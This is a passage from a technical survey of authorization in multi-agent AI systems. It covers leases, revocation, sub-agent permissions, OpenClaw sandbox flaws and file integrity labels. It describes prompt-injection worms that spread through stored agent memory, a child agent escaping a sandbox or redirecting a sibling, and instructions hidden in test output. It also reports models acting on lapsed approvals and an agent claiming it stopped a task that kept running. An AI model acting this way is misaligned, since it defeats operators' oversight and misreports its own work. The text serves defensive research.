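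Adding the expiry time creates a different problem. A job's grant must not outlast the grant it comes from. W's grant ends at 10:15 and P's at noon, so neither agent can authorize a job to run at 02:00, even a harmless one. A scheduler that followed the rule strictly would refuse every overnight job that either agent created, and the operator would have to authorize each one separately.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, proposes checking authorization at the moment an action takes effect. The service that carries out the action must find a current grant that covers exactly this effect and confirm that the facts behind the grant still hold. It can also use up a single-use grant in the same step as the action, so the approval cannot lapse between the two. The proposal responds to 17 security flaws that developers had fixed in three agent products. In 12 of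 them, an approval did not cover what the agent actually did. In the other five, the approval stayed in force after the facts it depended on changed.

Relying on the model to notice such changes works poorly. In tests with five models, a timely notice that an approval had lapsed prevented nearly all unauthorized actions by the GPT, Fable and Sonnet models, but fewer by Qwen and Gemma. Without a notice, all five mostly went ahead with the actions, even when they could have found the change by checking.

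R would still pass such a check if the check covered only R's own grant, which is current and allows deployment. To stop W's file, the authorization would also have to depend on where the file came from.

Maloyan and Namiot come closer to this with a check on the origin of scheduled actions. The owner must approve the exact action, and each approval works only once, so an attacker can't reuse an old approval or reword the instruction to get past the check. They prove that the check is sound if the deployment meets seven conditions. Their working code covers five of the ten places where an agent needs the check, and they leave measuring its effect on real attacks to later work.

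### Leases and revocation

A lease is a permission that ends automatically when a task or a set period is over. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) tests a version for coding agents called PORTICO, which withdraws access as soon as the part of the task that needed it is complete. Agents then tried to reuse the old access ten times, and PORTICO refused all ten. A comparison system that gave the same access but never withdrew it allowed all ten. Both systems completed the same share of tasks in this small test.

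But when a lease on access ends, whatever the agent made with that access remains. W's grant already works like a lease, since it ends at 10:15, yet the file in scripts/ stays. To help, a lease would also have to cover what W leaves behind. For example, the operator could let W's scheduled jobs and task-file entries expire with its grant unless someone renews them. This would be harder with ordinary files, because the team wants to keep most of W's work.

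Cascading revocation withdraws a grant and every grant derived from it. Chained tokens make this fairly easy, because an agent using a derived token must also present the parent token. A server that finds the parent token on a revocation list can then refuse the agent. Sharma and Shah (2026), in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, propose that every delegation record its parent, its expiry time and how to revoke it, but their design is untested.

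Scheduled jobs, settings and notes are outside the chain of tokens, so revoking a token does not affect them. The operator can find and stop an orphaned sub-agent because it is a running process, but a planted note does nothing visible until an agent reads it. The operator would need an index of everything written under each grant. W's signed requests to the server could provide part of this index, but they would not show copies that other programs made later.

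The index should also treat ordinary expiry differently from revocation after an attack. When W finishes a normal task, its scripts should stay in use, and perhaps only its scheduled jobs should stop. If the operator learns that someone misled W, R should not run any of W's recent files until a person has checked them.

### Checks when stored text re-enters an agent

*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (Zha and Wang, May 2026) demonstrates attacks that use stored instructions to spread from one agent to another. An agent reads a malicious message and saves it in a file it will later reread. When a timer next runs the agent, the stored text leads it to send a similar message to other agents in a shared channel, which then do the same. The attacks passed through three agents in a row without human help, including between different agent programs. In one test, an agent with few permissions passed the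 instructions to an agent that could run commands, which carried them out with its own permissions.

Zha and Wang argue that limiting permissions is a poor defense here, because the agent needs to write files and read them back. In their tests of one program, the attack failed completely only when they removed both file writing and messaging. The attack depends on the order of events: untrusted text enters a stored file, the file later reaches a program that acts on it, and that program takes a high-risk action, such as running a command or messaging another agent.

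Their defense, RTW-A, breaks this sequence at a different point for each kind of stored content:

- The agent cannot change files that define its identity and core rules while it runs.
- Notes about the current task have a lease and may not contain future actions or changes to permissions.
- New memories go into a holding area that the agent does not load automatically. The host program moves an entry into trusted memory only if it has an approved format and source, limited authority and a limited lifetime.
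- The host program marks other files that contain untrusted text, and refuses to show them to a model that can take high-risk actions.

An agent must also read new emails and web pages, which the host program could not have marked in advance. Once the agent reads one, the host program treats the model as contaminated. It blocks high-risk actions or asks for approval, and marks everything the model writes as untrusted. The model cannot remove these marks itself.

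Zha and Wang prove that no attack can complete the sequence under this defense. If the harmful text comes from a marked file, the host program blocks the read. If it comes from a new outside source, the host program blocks the high-risk action that would follow. The proof again depends on complete mediation, which here means that the host program checks every read that could influence an agent and every high-risk action. The marks must also stay with a file across sessions, even if its name changes.

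In tests on one of the three agent programs, the defense blocked every attack demonstrated in the paper, and the paper reports that ordinary work continued normally. It gives no success rates, number of trials or measurements of delay, so it is hard to judge how well the defense would handle new attacks or how often it would interrupt legitimate work.

The defense could apply to R, because Zha and Wang count running a file as one of the reads that need protection. If W had read a malicious web page before writing its script, the script would carry a mark, and R should not run it while R has permission to deploy. But R would have to check for marks, and R is not part of W's host program. The defense also covers only untrusted sources. If W simply misunderstood its task, the script would have no mark and R would deploy the software.

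### The cost to unattended work

All of these checks need a rule for what happens when nobody is available to answer a request for approval. An agent that asks at 02:00 will probably wait until morning, so scheduled agents depend on stored approvals. Zhang and colleagues found that limiting each approval to one task blocked all the attacks in their experiment, but users would then have to approve the same action again for every new task, which would mean every day for a nightly job.

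RTW-A could be just as restrictive for some common tasks. An agent that reads email overnight and sends a summary to a colleague would have to stop before sending, because the emails came from outside. Zha and Wang also acknowledge that their rules make memory less expressive. An agent could not remember an instruction like "send the sales figures every Monday", because the rules exclude storing future actions.

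Another option is to allow unattended runs but check them more closely, as the agent system described in *Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) does. Requests typed by the operator skip some of the checks for injected instructions, while requests from the scheduler or from email go through all of them. A model also reviews the result of an unattended run before the system delivers it, since no person is there to read it first. Brady ran the system for 23 days with one operator, which is too little to show how many attacks such checks would catch. The checks also test whether an action looks dangerous, so they could miss a deployment by a release service at its usual time, which would look normal.

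Zhang and colleagues suggest keeping approvals but recording the circumstances that made them reasonable, and asking again only if those circumstances change. For the nightly release, the operator could give the job its own grant, valid for a month and tied to the current contents of the script. R would then run without interruption as long as the script had not changed. If it had, R would hold the release until morning. The record would also have to cover any settings or shared code that the script loads. This would take little work if the release script changes a few times a year, but if W edits it every day, someone will have to review it every day before 02:00.

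## New agents and the permissions they start with

Scripts, scheduled jobs and notes have no effect until another program acts on them, but a new agent can start work immediately. The program that starts the agent must set its permissions. If those permissions come from a default setting or a configuration file, W could start a helper with permissions that W lacks.

### Four starting rules

At 10:05, W starts a helper, H, to check a script. Three sets of limits could apply to H:

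- W has its usual 110 permissions: it may read all 100 files and write the ten in scripts/. Its settings also explicitly prohibit writing to the five files in config/.
- W gives H a role called "general", which allows reading and writing every file (200 permissions).
- The operator's settings for helpers that check code allow only reading (100 permissions).

The host program, which runs both agents, could combine these limits in several ways:

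| Starting rule | H's permissions | Beyond W's permissions | Beyond the operator's settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the parent's permissions | 110 | None | 10 |
| Take the role's permissions | 200 | 90 | 100 |
| Take the role's permissions, minus the parent's explicit prohibitions | 195 | 85 | 95 |
| Intersect the parent's permissions, the role's and the operator's settings | 100 | None | None |

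Copying permissions satisfies attenuation, since a grant may equal the one it comes from. But copying never narrows permissions, and here it lets H write to ten files that the operator wanted to protect. Inheriting prohibitions gives H 85 permissions that W lacks. W never received permission to change the source code, so nobody wrote a rule against it for H to inherit.

Only the intersection guarantees that H stays within all the limits:

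C_H = C_W ∩ C_role ∩ C_target

C_target is the operator's settings for the new agent. As with Landlock's rules, the result cannot contain anything outside C_W. H's grant should also expire by 10:15, when W's does. Any sandbox around W must also apply to H, because permission to run commands allows much more outside a sandbox than inside one.

*Metis* (2026) uses a version of this rule for tools. A child gets only the tools that its parent can see and that two lists allow, one for the child's role and one for the request. Metis then removes any tools the role prohibits. A missing list adds no restriction, so a child with neither list and no prohibitions gets all the tools its parent can see. This default is easy to overlook, though it never gives the child a tool its parent lacks.

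Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026), in *L3M*, describe a system built at Amazon that also limits a child agent to the permissions found in both its own grant and its parent's. They used the proof checker Lean to prove that the child's resulting grant never exceeds its parent's when the child starts. The guarantee is weaker for later changes, because a new grant to an existing agent has to stay within the authority of whoever issues it, but not within that of every ancestor.

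### What current coding agents do

Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, studied the source code of eleven coding agents, mostly in their July 2026 releases. Nine could start sub-agents, one of them through an extension, and they used quite different rules:

| Agent | What a child starts with |
|---|---|
| Codex | The parent's sandbox and execution policy, with some filtering of tools |
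| Gemini CLI | The tools listed in the child's own definition |
| OpenCode | The child's own rules, plus the parent's prohibitions |
| Hermes | Only tools the parent also has, minus six that children may never use |

A list of tools can be misleading, however, because one tool may do the work of several others. In *AuthorityLens*, Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026) instead measured which outcomes each agent could cause. Their list has 599 entries, which include reading stored credentials and deleting files beyond the workspace. For each entry, they checked whether an agent could cause the outcome alone or only with someone else's approval. An agent scored 1 for an outcome it could cause alone, a half if it needed one other party, and so on. Its overall score was the average across the whole list.

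In Codex, the main agent and the child agents it started all scored 0.764 in the modes with approvals and 1.000 with full access. In OpenCode, even the "Explore" child agent, meant for searching code, matched the main agent's 0.896 because it kept broad access to the shell. Roles made more difference in Gemini CLI. In its default mode, the main agent and a general-purpose child agent both scored 0.527, but a child agent that investigates code scored 0.115.

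In OpenCode, too, a restriction on the main agent does not seem to reach every child agent. Plan mode stops the main agent from editing most files with the editing tool, but Chen and colleagues found that it could delegate to a child that edits files normally. The main agent could already change the files through its shell, so delegating only made these edits more convenient.

These measurements agree with the test by Li and colleagues, in which a child could write outside the workspace exactly when its parent could. Copying the parent's permissions is common and doesn't break the attenuation rule. But if an attacker misleads a child that needed only to read, the attacker also gets the parent's write access.

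Permissions can also move from a child to its parent. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a sub-agent running in the background shows its permission requests to the user in the main session. If the user gives an approval that lasts beyond one request, it applies to the whole session, including the main conversation. A user who trusts a narrow sub-agent with an operation may therefore allow the main agent to perform it too. Attenuation compares a child's permissions with its parent's when the child starts, so it would not detect this later change.

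### Sandbox failures in OpenClaw

Three flaws in OpenClaw, the personal agent program, show what can happen when the limits on a parent do not reach its children.

The first flaw became public in March 2026. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-32048* (2026), an entry in a database of flaws in open-source software, a sandboxed session could start a child under another agent's configuration, and the child ran without a sandbox if that configuration had it turned off. All versions before 2026.3.1 had the flaw. GitLab's *GHSA-p7gr-f84w-hqg5* (2026) reports that version 2026.3.1 fixed it by making the child inherit the sandbox.

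That fix didn't cover every way of starting an agent. GitLab's *GHSA-474h-prjg-mmw3* (2026) describes how a sandboxed session in OpenClaw versions before 2026.3.2 could start an agent program directly on the host machine. Since 2026.3.2, OpenClaw has refused to start this type of agent from a sandboxed session. It also rejects requests to run this type inside a sandbox, instead of accepting them and running the agent without one.

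A sandboxed program normally cannot start anything outside its own sandbox. In these cases, it could do so through OpenClaw, which had the necessary permissions. This makes OpenClaw a confused deputy, like the compiler at Tymshare. Starting the child was a legitimate operation, but OpenClaw did not check it against the limits of the session that made the request.

The remaining flaw let a sandboxed worker escape its limits through an existing agent instead of a new one. OSV's *GHSA-4w7m-58cg-cmff* (2026) explains that the worker could stop or redirect a sibling, another agent with the same parent. A redirected sibling would carry out the worker's instructions with its own, broader set of tools. OpenClaw checked the request against the parent's scope, which covered both children, when it should have checked whether the worker had started the sibling. The flaw affected versions up to 2026.3.8.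 Version 2026.3.11 removed the control tool from workers that have no children of their own and limited other agents to controlling their own descendants.

Intersecting permissions at the start would not have prevented this. The worker would still have gained by directing the sibling, even if both children had started with fewer permissions than their parent. This is the same problem as W's influence over R, except that here the message arrives immediately.

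Two agents may also influence each other through a directory they share, without using the control tool at all.

### What children inherit besides permissions

*When Child Inherits* (Cai, Zhang and Hei, 2026) extends the question from permissions to memory and control. It represents a group of agents as a tree in which every agent except the main one has one parent. Each child also has a role, a set of powers such as starting or stopping agents, a rule for how much of its parent's memory it receives, and a lifespan.

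In a secure system, a child agent may use only the tools and other resources its role allows, and may receive only the memory its inheritance rule allows. An agent may stop only its own direct children, except for the main agent, which may stop any agent.

They tested OpenClaw and compared its design with those of Hermes and Agent Zero, another open-source agent program. They found four failures:

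| Failure | Demonstration in OpenClaw | Hermes and Agent Zero |
|---|---|---|
| A child inherits too much memory | A helper started to tell jokes obeyed a trigger word meant for the main agent | Less exposed, since a child starts from a prompt for its role |
| A child's tools do not match its role | A helper with an unrelated task ran a planted program and set it to run at every login | Present, but harder to exploit |
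| Agents' memories become outdated | The main agent's record that a file was safe remained after a helper changed the file | Present |
| An agent stops its sibling | A helper that reported prices stopped another that tracked them | Did not apply, because neither program has long-lived child sessions |

Cai and colleagues reproduced the failures in OpenClaw with models from five other companies. They conclude that the problem lies in how OpenClaw manages agents, so changing the model would not fix it. These demonstrations do not show how often such attacks would succeed in ordinary use.

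The program set to run at login would also outlast the helper's grant, as W's cron job would.

Two studies judged Hermes by different standards. Barbaste and colleagues found that it prevents child agents from getting tools their parents lack, while Cai and colleagues found that it doesn't match tools to roles. Both findings can be true, because attenuation only prevents a child agent from getting more than its parent has. A parent with powerful tools can still pass all the permitted ones to a child agent that needs only one.

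When Cai and colleagues tested sibling agents in what they call OpenClaw version 3.13, one agent could stop another. If this is release 2026.3.13, this was still possible after the fix in version 2026.3.11, which limited the control tool. They had enabled command-line access, which may have provided another route. A check on one tool protects a sibling only if every other way of stopping it has the same check.

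### A registry of roles

Cai and colleagues propose an Agent Capability Registry to control which tools an agent can use and whether it can stop other agents. When a parent agent starts a child agent, the registry records the child's powers and the resources its role allows. Nobody can change this record afterwards. An enforcement point checks every tool call and every attempt to start or stop an agent, and refuses anything the record does not list. If an agent tries to stop a sibling, the system suspends the action and asks their shared parent.

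Their soundness theorem has two parts. The first is that, for every child b,

Access(b) ⊆ τ(ρ(b))

Here ρ(b) is the child's role and τ(ρ(b)) is the set of resources that role allows. The second is that b can start, stop or otherwise manage agents only by using powers in its own record. Both follow fairly directly from the assumption that the enforcement point checks every action.

The theorem compares a child's permissions with its role's, not its parent's. In the earlier example, H could use all 200 permissions of the "general" role without violating the theorem, although W has only 110. Cai and colleagues prevent this with a separate rule that a parent may grant only permissions it holds. With that rule, the proof that delegation cannot amplify permissions applies to the chain. But a role's list may then include permissions the parent lacks, so the registry must either refuse to start the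 child or shorten the list. Intersecting the list with the parent's permissions would shorten it automatically.

Making the record permanent prevents an attacker from persuading anyone to add a permission later, but it also prevents the operator from withdrawing one. H's record would need to include the 10:15 expiry from the start, or the operator would have to stop H altogether.

Cai and colleagues propose giving a child agent only the parts of its parent's memory that its role needs, and keeping a shared log of corrections. Before relying on something it inherited, the child would check whether its parent had since withdrawn it. Someone would first have to label each part of the memory correctly, which they leave to future work. They tested the attacks but not these defenses.

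### How KeyKOS and EROS confine a new program

An older approach is the capability system, in which a program that creates another can give it only capabilities the creator already holds, or capabilities for objects the creator newly creates. A 1966 MIT design worked this way.

In Lampson's confinement problem, a customer runs someone else's program and wants to keep it from leaking the customer's data. Endowment alone does not solve this problem, because the program may also need private data of its own that the customer should not see, and therefore capabilities that the customer does not have.

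KeyKOS solved it with a factory, a trusted part of the system that creates copies of a program. The steps are roughly as follows:

1. The developer puts the program and the capabilities it needs into the factory, then seals it.
2. The factory keeps track of any capabilities that could let the program communicate with the outside. KeyKOS calls these holes.
3. Before starting a copy, the customer asks whether the factory has any holes beyond those the customer accepts.
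4. If it has none, the customer starts a copy and supplies whatever else it should have, such as access to one input file.

The customer never needs to read the program. The factory certifies what the program can reach, rather than whether its code is well behaved.

EROS, a later operating system based on KeyKOS, calls this component a constructor. The constructor examines the capabilities that a new program would start with. A capability passes if it and everything reachable through it permit only reading, if it leads to another constructor whose programs are confined, or if the customer has explicitly accepted it. In 2000, Jonathan Shapiro and Sam Weber published a proof that this test is enough to confine a program in a formal model of EROS. The proof does not address covert channels, such as variations in processor load.

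Attenuation depends on how a child's permissions compare with its parent's, while confinement depends on how a program can affect the outside. A confined program may hold permissions that its creator lacks, such as permission to read the developer's private data, but it can affect the outside only through capabilities that its creator supplied or accepted.

Confinement would be a useful addition for W and H. If W started H with only read permission, H could not leave a file for R, whatever H's code did. But if W gave H permission to write to scripts/, the constructor would treat this as an outlet W had chosen, and H could then write a file that caused a deployment. W already had that authority, and the constructor does not limit what W may share.

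### CapScope

Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026), in *Authority Is Not a String*, apply similar ideas to a coding agent. In their system, CapScope, a model predicts the permissions the whole task will need before any agent reads the repository's contents, using only the user's request and the file names. The host program checks this prediction and fixes it as a limit for the task. Later, when one agent delegates to another, the delegating agent proposes a list of permissions, and the host program removes any that exceed the limit.

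Each agent has its own list of permissions, which the model cannot change. In one example, an agent called the runner executes tests and another called the patcher changes the source code. An attacker has hidden an instruction in the test output telling the agent to replace a security key. The runner reads the instruction but has no permission to write source files, so the host program blocks the change. The patcher can still repair the code.

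Bouras and colleagues compared CapScope with three other arrangements on five small Python repairs. They put an instruction from an attacker in one of five places, such as a source comment or the test output, and ran each combination three times:

| Limits on agents | Attacks that succeeded | Repairs completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra limits | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 seconds |
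| One fixed list of prohibited actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 seconds |
| One policy fitted to the task, shared by all agents | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 seconds |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 seconds |

The fixed list hardly helped because the attacks used ordinary project operations. A policy fitted to the task removed unnecessary permissions, but it had to let every agent do whatever any of them needed. CapScope did much better than that policy, which suggests that giving each agent separate permissions matters a great deal. The model still attempted the attacker's action in 34 of CapScope's 75 runs.

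CapScope took more than twice as long on average as the system without permission limits, partly because agents often repeated a blocked action. The median run took 208 seconds, and five runs reached the 15-minute limit. Of the seven failed repairs, two failed because the initial prediction had missed a permission they needed. In two others, the runner found the right change but it never reached the patcher. The remaining three had working code but ran out of time.

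Unlike strict attenuation, CapScope lets an agent give its child a permission that the parent cannot use directly. A main agent that can only read files can still give the patcher permission to write them, as long as the task's limit includes writing. *Proof-of-Continuity* makes a similar distinction between performing an action and causing it. This arrangement can be sensible for a coordinator that doesn't edit anything, but the coordinator can then cause, through its children, any action that the task's limit allows.

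This may help explain the three attacks that remained, which all came through a project instruction file that the main agent normally loads. Bouras and colleagues explain that an attack can succeed if a helper's permissions are broader than necessary, or if the hidden text influences what the main agent asks for. Separating the agents doesn't help much if an attacker can mislead the one that assigns permissions.

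The evaluation used one model and small projects, so longer tasks may need more exceptions. CapScope checks the command an agent runs but not everything the command then does, such as the repository code that a test suite executes. Bouras and colleagues say CapScope also needs a process sandbox, so the limits on scripts matter here too.

### Agent libOS

*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) builds the rule into a larger runtime, the software that runs and supervises agents. An action needs a suitable permission and must also fall within any limit the operator has set for the task. Human approval cannot replace a missing permission. When an agent starts a child, it may pass on equal or narrower permissions, and the child's task limit can only stay the same or shrink.

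The runtime can also save an agent's state and later start a new agent from it, which could bring back permissions the operator has since withdrawn. Agent libOS therefore compares the saved permissions with the current ones and keeps only those that are still valid, so an agent started at 10:20 from a copy of W saved at 10:05 would not get W's expired grant.

Zhang tested the runtime on 33 scripted tasks, then removed some of its protections:

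| Version | Tasks that passed the safety test | Unauthorized effects |
|---|---|---|
| Complete runtime | 33 of 33 | 0 of 119 |
| No narrowing when an agent starts a child | 32 of 33 | 1 of 120 |
| No separation between agents' stored data | 31 of 33 | 2 of 121 |
| Simple tool wrapper without the runtime | 13 of 33 | 20 of 29 |

Removing the narrowing rule allowed one unauthorized effect that the other checks did not stop, but a single scripted case is not enough to judge how important the rule would be in practice. The wrapper is a deliberately simple baseline, so its poor result does not represent commercial agents.

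In a separate test, a real model completed 12 longer workflows without a safety failure. Only some of the workflows contained planted instructions, and all the runs used one model configuration. CapScope provides better evidence about attacks on delegated work because its model had to respond to a hidden instruction in every run. Agent libOS covers more ways an agent can change over time, including saved copies and new tools.

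Neither system's rule for new agents applies to R, which the operator starts separately.

### Sharing a budget between children

Some limits apply to things agents use up, such as money, computing time or calls to a model. Checking that no child's limit exceeds its parent's is not enough to control total use. If W has 80 model calls left and starts three helpers with a limit of 80 each, no helper's limit exceeds what W has left, but together they can make 240 calls.

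One solution is to lend the budget. In L3M, the system that Eisenach and colleagues built, a parent lends its children a certain number of model calls. If B is W's remaining budget and bᵢ is the amount lent to the i-th helper, the loans must satisfy

b₁ + b₂ + b₃ ≤ B

W could lend each helper 20 calls and keep 20. Eisenach and colleagues prove that all the agents below W then stay within W's budget. Their proof covers one batch of loans, and they say that later loans and repayments need a further condition.

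Agent libOS instead counts each use against the agent and all its ancestors, so a call by H counts against H, W and P. The helpers don't need fixed shares, so one can use calls that another doesn't need, but the total stays within W's limit.

Helpers that work at the same time can also exceed a shared limit. If ten calls remain and two helpers each check the limit before using eight, both checks could succeed. To prevent this, Agent libOS can reserve the maximum amount before an operation starts, then return what the agent didn't use. If it can't determine whether the operation happened, it may count the full amount as used.

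Many coding agents also limit how deeply sub-agents can be nested and how many can run at once. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, Claude Code allows three layers of nesting and 20 simultaneous sub-agents by default, though resumed sub-agents and some copies of a conversation can push the number above 20. Barbaste and colleagues found that Hermes normally permits one layer and three sub-agents at a time. The sub-agent extension for Pi, another coding agent, doesn't limit depth. Such limits help control costs, but an agent can still start far more than 20 sub-agents in a day if each one finishes quickly.

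Budgets protect poorly against harm that takes only one action. W can cause the deployment by writing a single file, which any useful budget would allow.

### Children that outlive their parent

A helper may still be running after its parent has finished or lost its permissions. If helper H is still running after 10:15, an enforcement point should refuse its actions because H's grant has expired too. This works only for actions that pass through an enforcement point, so a process that already has a file open, or that runs under a more powerful account, may be able to continue.

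The operator should therefore stop the helpers as well as end their grants. Barbaste and colleagues found that in Claude Code, canceling a parent also cancels its children, but not the reverse. But Li and colleagues showed that Claude Code can report that it has stopped a background task when the process is still running. A child on another machine, or one started by a separate service, needs its own stop signal.

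L3M records every agent's parent and uses that record for cleanup. When someone retires an agent, the system also retires all its descendants, beginning with the most distant. It deletes their grants so that nobody can run those agents again with the old permissions. KeyKOS and EROS instead made a program's existence depend on its storage. The program's creator supplied the storage from a source called a space bank, and destroying the bank could reclaim the memory of every program that depended on it, even if those programs would not stop.

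Stopping an agent does not erase what it has already passed to other agents. In OpenClaw, a child agent may keep a copy of its parent's memory from when the child started. If an attacker had planted an instruction in that memory, the child could still follow it after the parent deleted its own copy. Cai and colleagues' log of corrections is meant to prevent this, but it has to reach every surviving child.

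When L3M retires an agent, it keeps the agent's work, which is usually what the user wants. So a release script that H had written would still be there for R to run at 02:00.

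## Labels that stay with a file until it is run

To limit a script that W or its helper left behind, an operating system could store with the file a record of the permissions its writers had, and apply that record when R runs the script at 02:00. Researchers have attached labels to files for similar reasons since the 1970s, and common operating systems already use simple versions of these labels.

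### Biba's integrity levels

In 1977, Kenneth Biba described several rules for protecting information from sabotage on a secure version of Multics, an early operating system that many people could use at once. Each program and each file has an integrity level. A program's level reflects how much trust its user deserves, and a file's level reflects how much harm an improper change could do. The model forbids less trusted information from flowing up into more important files. Wei and Xiong point out that this mirrors an earlier model for secrecy, in which secrets must not flow down to people with less clearance.

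Under Biba's strict policy, a program may read only files at or above its own level and write only to files at or below that level. If R had a high level and W's file had a low one, R could not read the file.

The low-water-mark rule is more flexible. A program p may read any file f, but reading a low file lowers the program's level:

level(p) ← min(level(p), level(f))

The program may still write only to files at or below its current level. After reading W's file, R would drop to that file's level and could no longer change the software in service. Biba proved that under this rule, information can never reach a file at a higher level than the one it came from, however many programs pass it along. This is because a program's level is never above that of anything it has read.

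Biba also saw that the rule would be awkward to use. A program can lock itself out of files it needs just by reading something, and it has to restart to recover.

Another version lowers the file's level when a less trusted program writes to it. Biba thought this unsuitable because it allows the improper change and only makes it visible. This is less of a drawback for scripts, because a bad script does nothing until a program runs it, and the system can still act on the lowered level before then.

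### Marks in common operating systems

Unix-like systems use a setuid bit to mark programs that run with their owner's permissions. Linux clears this bit when an ordinary user's process writes to the file. Otherwise, anyone who could change the file could run their own code with the owner's permissions. But clearing the bit removes only the permissions that come from it. R's own account is allowed to deploy, so R would run W's file with that permission whether or not the bit was set.

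Windows has used integrity levels since Windows Vista. Most programs run at a medium level, and some exposed ones, such as parts of web browsers, run at a low level. By default, a low process cannot write to a medium file. When a user starts a program, Windows gives the new process the lower of two levels:

level(new process) = min(level(user), level(program file))

A program file with a low level runs at a low level even if an administrator starts it. Scripts can avoid this limit because Windows uses the interpreter's level and ignores the script's. Copying can also remove the limit. Windows doesn't lower a process's level when it reads a low-level file, so a medium-level program can copy that file into a new one, which will normally have a medium level.

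Windows and macOS also mark downloads. On Windows, the browser adds a "Mark of the Web" in a separate stream of data attached to the file, and on macOS, it adds a quarantine attribute. Windows may then show a warning, and Microsoft Office may open the document in a restricted view. macOS checks downloaded software before it first runs and asks the user to confirm. The program that downloads the file has to add the mark, and many command-line tools don't. The mark can also be lost when someone copies the file to a disk that can't store it, or extracts the file from an archive with a program that ignores the mark. Once the user approves a downloaded program, it usually runs with the user's ordinary permissions. W's file would have no mark, since W wrote it locally.

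### An authority ceiling

For W and R, a few levels of trust are not enough. The system needs to know which effects W's file may cause. An authority ceiling is a label that gives the most authority that running a file may exercise. A new file starts with no limit. When a process p writes to a file f, the system reduces the file's ceiling:

ceiling(f) ← ceiling(f) ∩ authority(p)

When a program runs f, the new process receives only what the runner and the ceiling both allow:

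authority(new process) = authority(runner) ∩ ceiling(f)

The writing rule is Biba's low-water mark for files, with sets of effects in place of levels. The running rule adapts the Windows rule about new processes in the same way. The combination is not an existing product, although a Linux research system comes close.

In these formulas, authority(p) must be a set that the system can look up. It therefore includes only what p may do directly, after any reductions, not what p could cause through other programs. W could already cause a deployment through R before the operator introduced the rule, so a ceiling that included W's indirect authority would still permit one.

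The rule guarantees that running f can never produce an effect that one of its writers lacked permission to produce when writing. The proof is by induction on the number of writes:

1. After the first write, by p₁, the ceiling equals authority(p₁).
2. Suppose that after n writes, the ceiling lies within the authority of every writer so far. The next write, by pₙ₊₁, changes it to ceiling(f) ∩ authority(pₙ₊₁). This set lies within both parts, so it lies within the authority of all n + 1 writers.
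3. A process that runs f receives authority(runner) ∩ ceiling(f). This lies within the ceiling, and so within every writer's authority.

The guarantee also covers chains of scripts. Suppose the process running f writes a second file, g, and another program runs g. The ceiling of g lies within the authority of the process that wrote it, which lies within the authority of everyone who wrote f. The same argument applies to each further file.

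### Running W's file under the ceiling

R and W share only the 100 read permissions. So when R runs a file that W wrote at 10:05, the script can read the repository, but the system refuses the deployment.

| Who has written to the file | Ceiling | What the script may do when R runs it |
|---|---|---|
| The operator | Everything, including deployment | Read 100 files and deploy |
| W | W's 110 permissions | Read 100 files |
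| P | P's 200 permissions | Read 100 files |
| The operator, then W | W's 110 permissions | Read 100 files |

In the last case, that night's release will fail even if W only corrects a spelling mistake in a comment in the operator's release script. The operator cannot fix this by editing the file again, because intersecting permissions can never add any back. Someone has to create a new file or lift the restriction after a review.

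The rule must also specify whether the ceiling keeps the grant's expiry time. W's grant ends at 10:15, so if the ceiling kept that limit, the script could do nothing at 02:00, not even read a file. The team wants W's scripts to remain useful, so the ceiling should probably record what W could do at 10:05 and omit the expiry time.

Without exceptions, the rule would also limit the software that R deploys. Because P writes the source code, the deployed software could only read and write the repository, so an online shop, for example, could not take orders. The rule suits scripts that run with special permissions, but a team would need some way to lift a ceiling before applying it to everything an agent writes.

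### What the proof requires

The proof holds only under several conditions:

- An enforcement point must see every write and update the ceiling in the same step. Nobody who can write to a file may raise its ceiling.
- The system must recognize every way of running a file. This includes scripts that run through an interpreter and shared code that a program loads after it starts.
- A process must not regain authority after it starts. It could do so by finding a deployment key on the disk, or by asking another service to deploy. Requests between programs therefore need to carry the limit as well.
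- The ceiling must follow the file's contents into copies, and a file with no label must not count as unlimited.
- The labels and the enforcement points must use the same list of effects. The Linux kernel can observe files and network connections, but someone has to define which of these amount to a deployment.

These conditions are another form of complete mediation. They are easier to meet on one machine than across a company's systems.

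### A Linux system with similar rules

In *Trojan Horse Resistant Discretionary Access Control* (2009), Mao, Li and colleagues describe a Linux kernel module called IFEDAC that works in nearly the same way. They argue that ordinary systems hold one user responsible for each request, even though the people who wrote the program or its input may also have influenced the request. IFEDAC therefore labels each process and file with the set of parties who may have affected it. These parties are the ordinary user accounts and "net", which stands for anyone on the network.

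When a process writes to a file, IFEDAC adds the process's set of parties to the file's set. When a process reads or runs a file, IFEDAC adds the file's set to the process's. A process may open a file only if every party in the process's set has permission to do so.

Adding a name to a label limits a process in the same way as lowering its authority ceiling, because the process must then also stay within that name's permissions. Suppose W and R had separate accounts, and deploying meant writing to a protected directory. At 02:00, the label of the process running W's file would contain both R and W. W has no permission to write to that directory, so IFEDAC would block the write.

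Names have a practical advantage over stored permissions because IFEDAC looks up each party's permissions when the process requests access. If the operator takes a permission away from W, the change also applies to files that W wrote earlier. However, ordinary expiry would have the same effect, so if W's account lost its access at 10:15, W's scripts would stop working too.

IFEDAC cautiously assumes that everyone with permission to write to an unlabeled file has influenced it. Existing scripts in scripts/ would therefore start with W in their labels if W could write to them, even if W never did.

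Some programs, such as web servers, could not work under these rules, because they have to receive network traffic and could then no longer open files that are closed to strangers. IFEDAC therefore lets administrators make exceptions for programs that they trust to handle input safely. These exceptions can cover reading a file or receiving network data, but not running a file. Mao and colleagues also consider whether every process would eventually end up with the most restrictive label. They reply that the system's first process stays clean and keeps starting new clean ones. That is true, but starting clean processes doesn't remove the label from a file that already has one.

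### Files that programs obey

A settings file or a note in an agent's memory can control a program without ever running. The kernel sees only that a program reads it. One remedy is to apply the low-water-mark rule to reading as well:

authority(p) ← authority(p) ∩ ceiling(f)

However, R has to read the software before deploying it, and P may have written any part of it. R would therefore lose its permission to deploy as soon as it read the software. A narrower version would apply the rule only to files that R obeys, such as its settings, but the operator would have to list all of those files.

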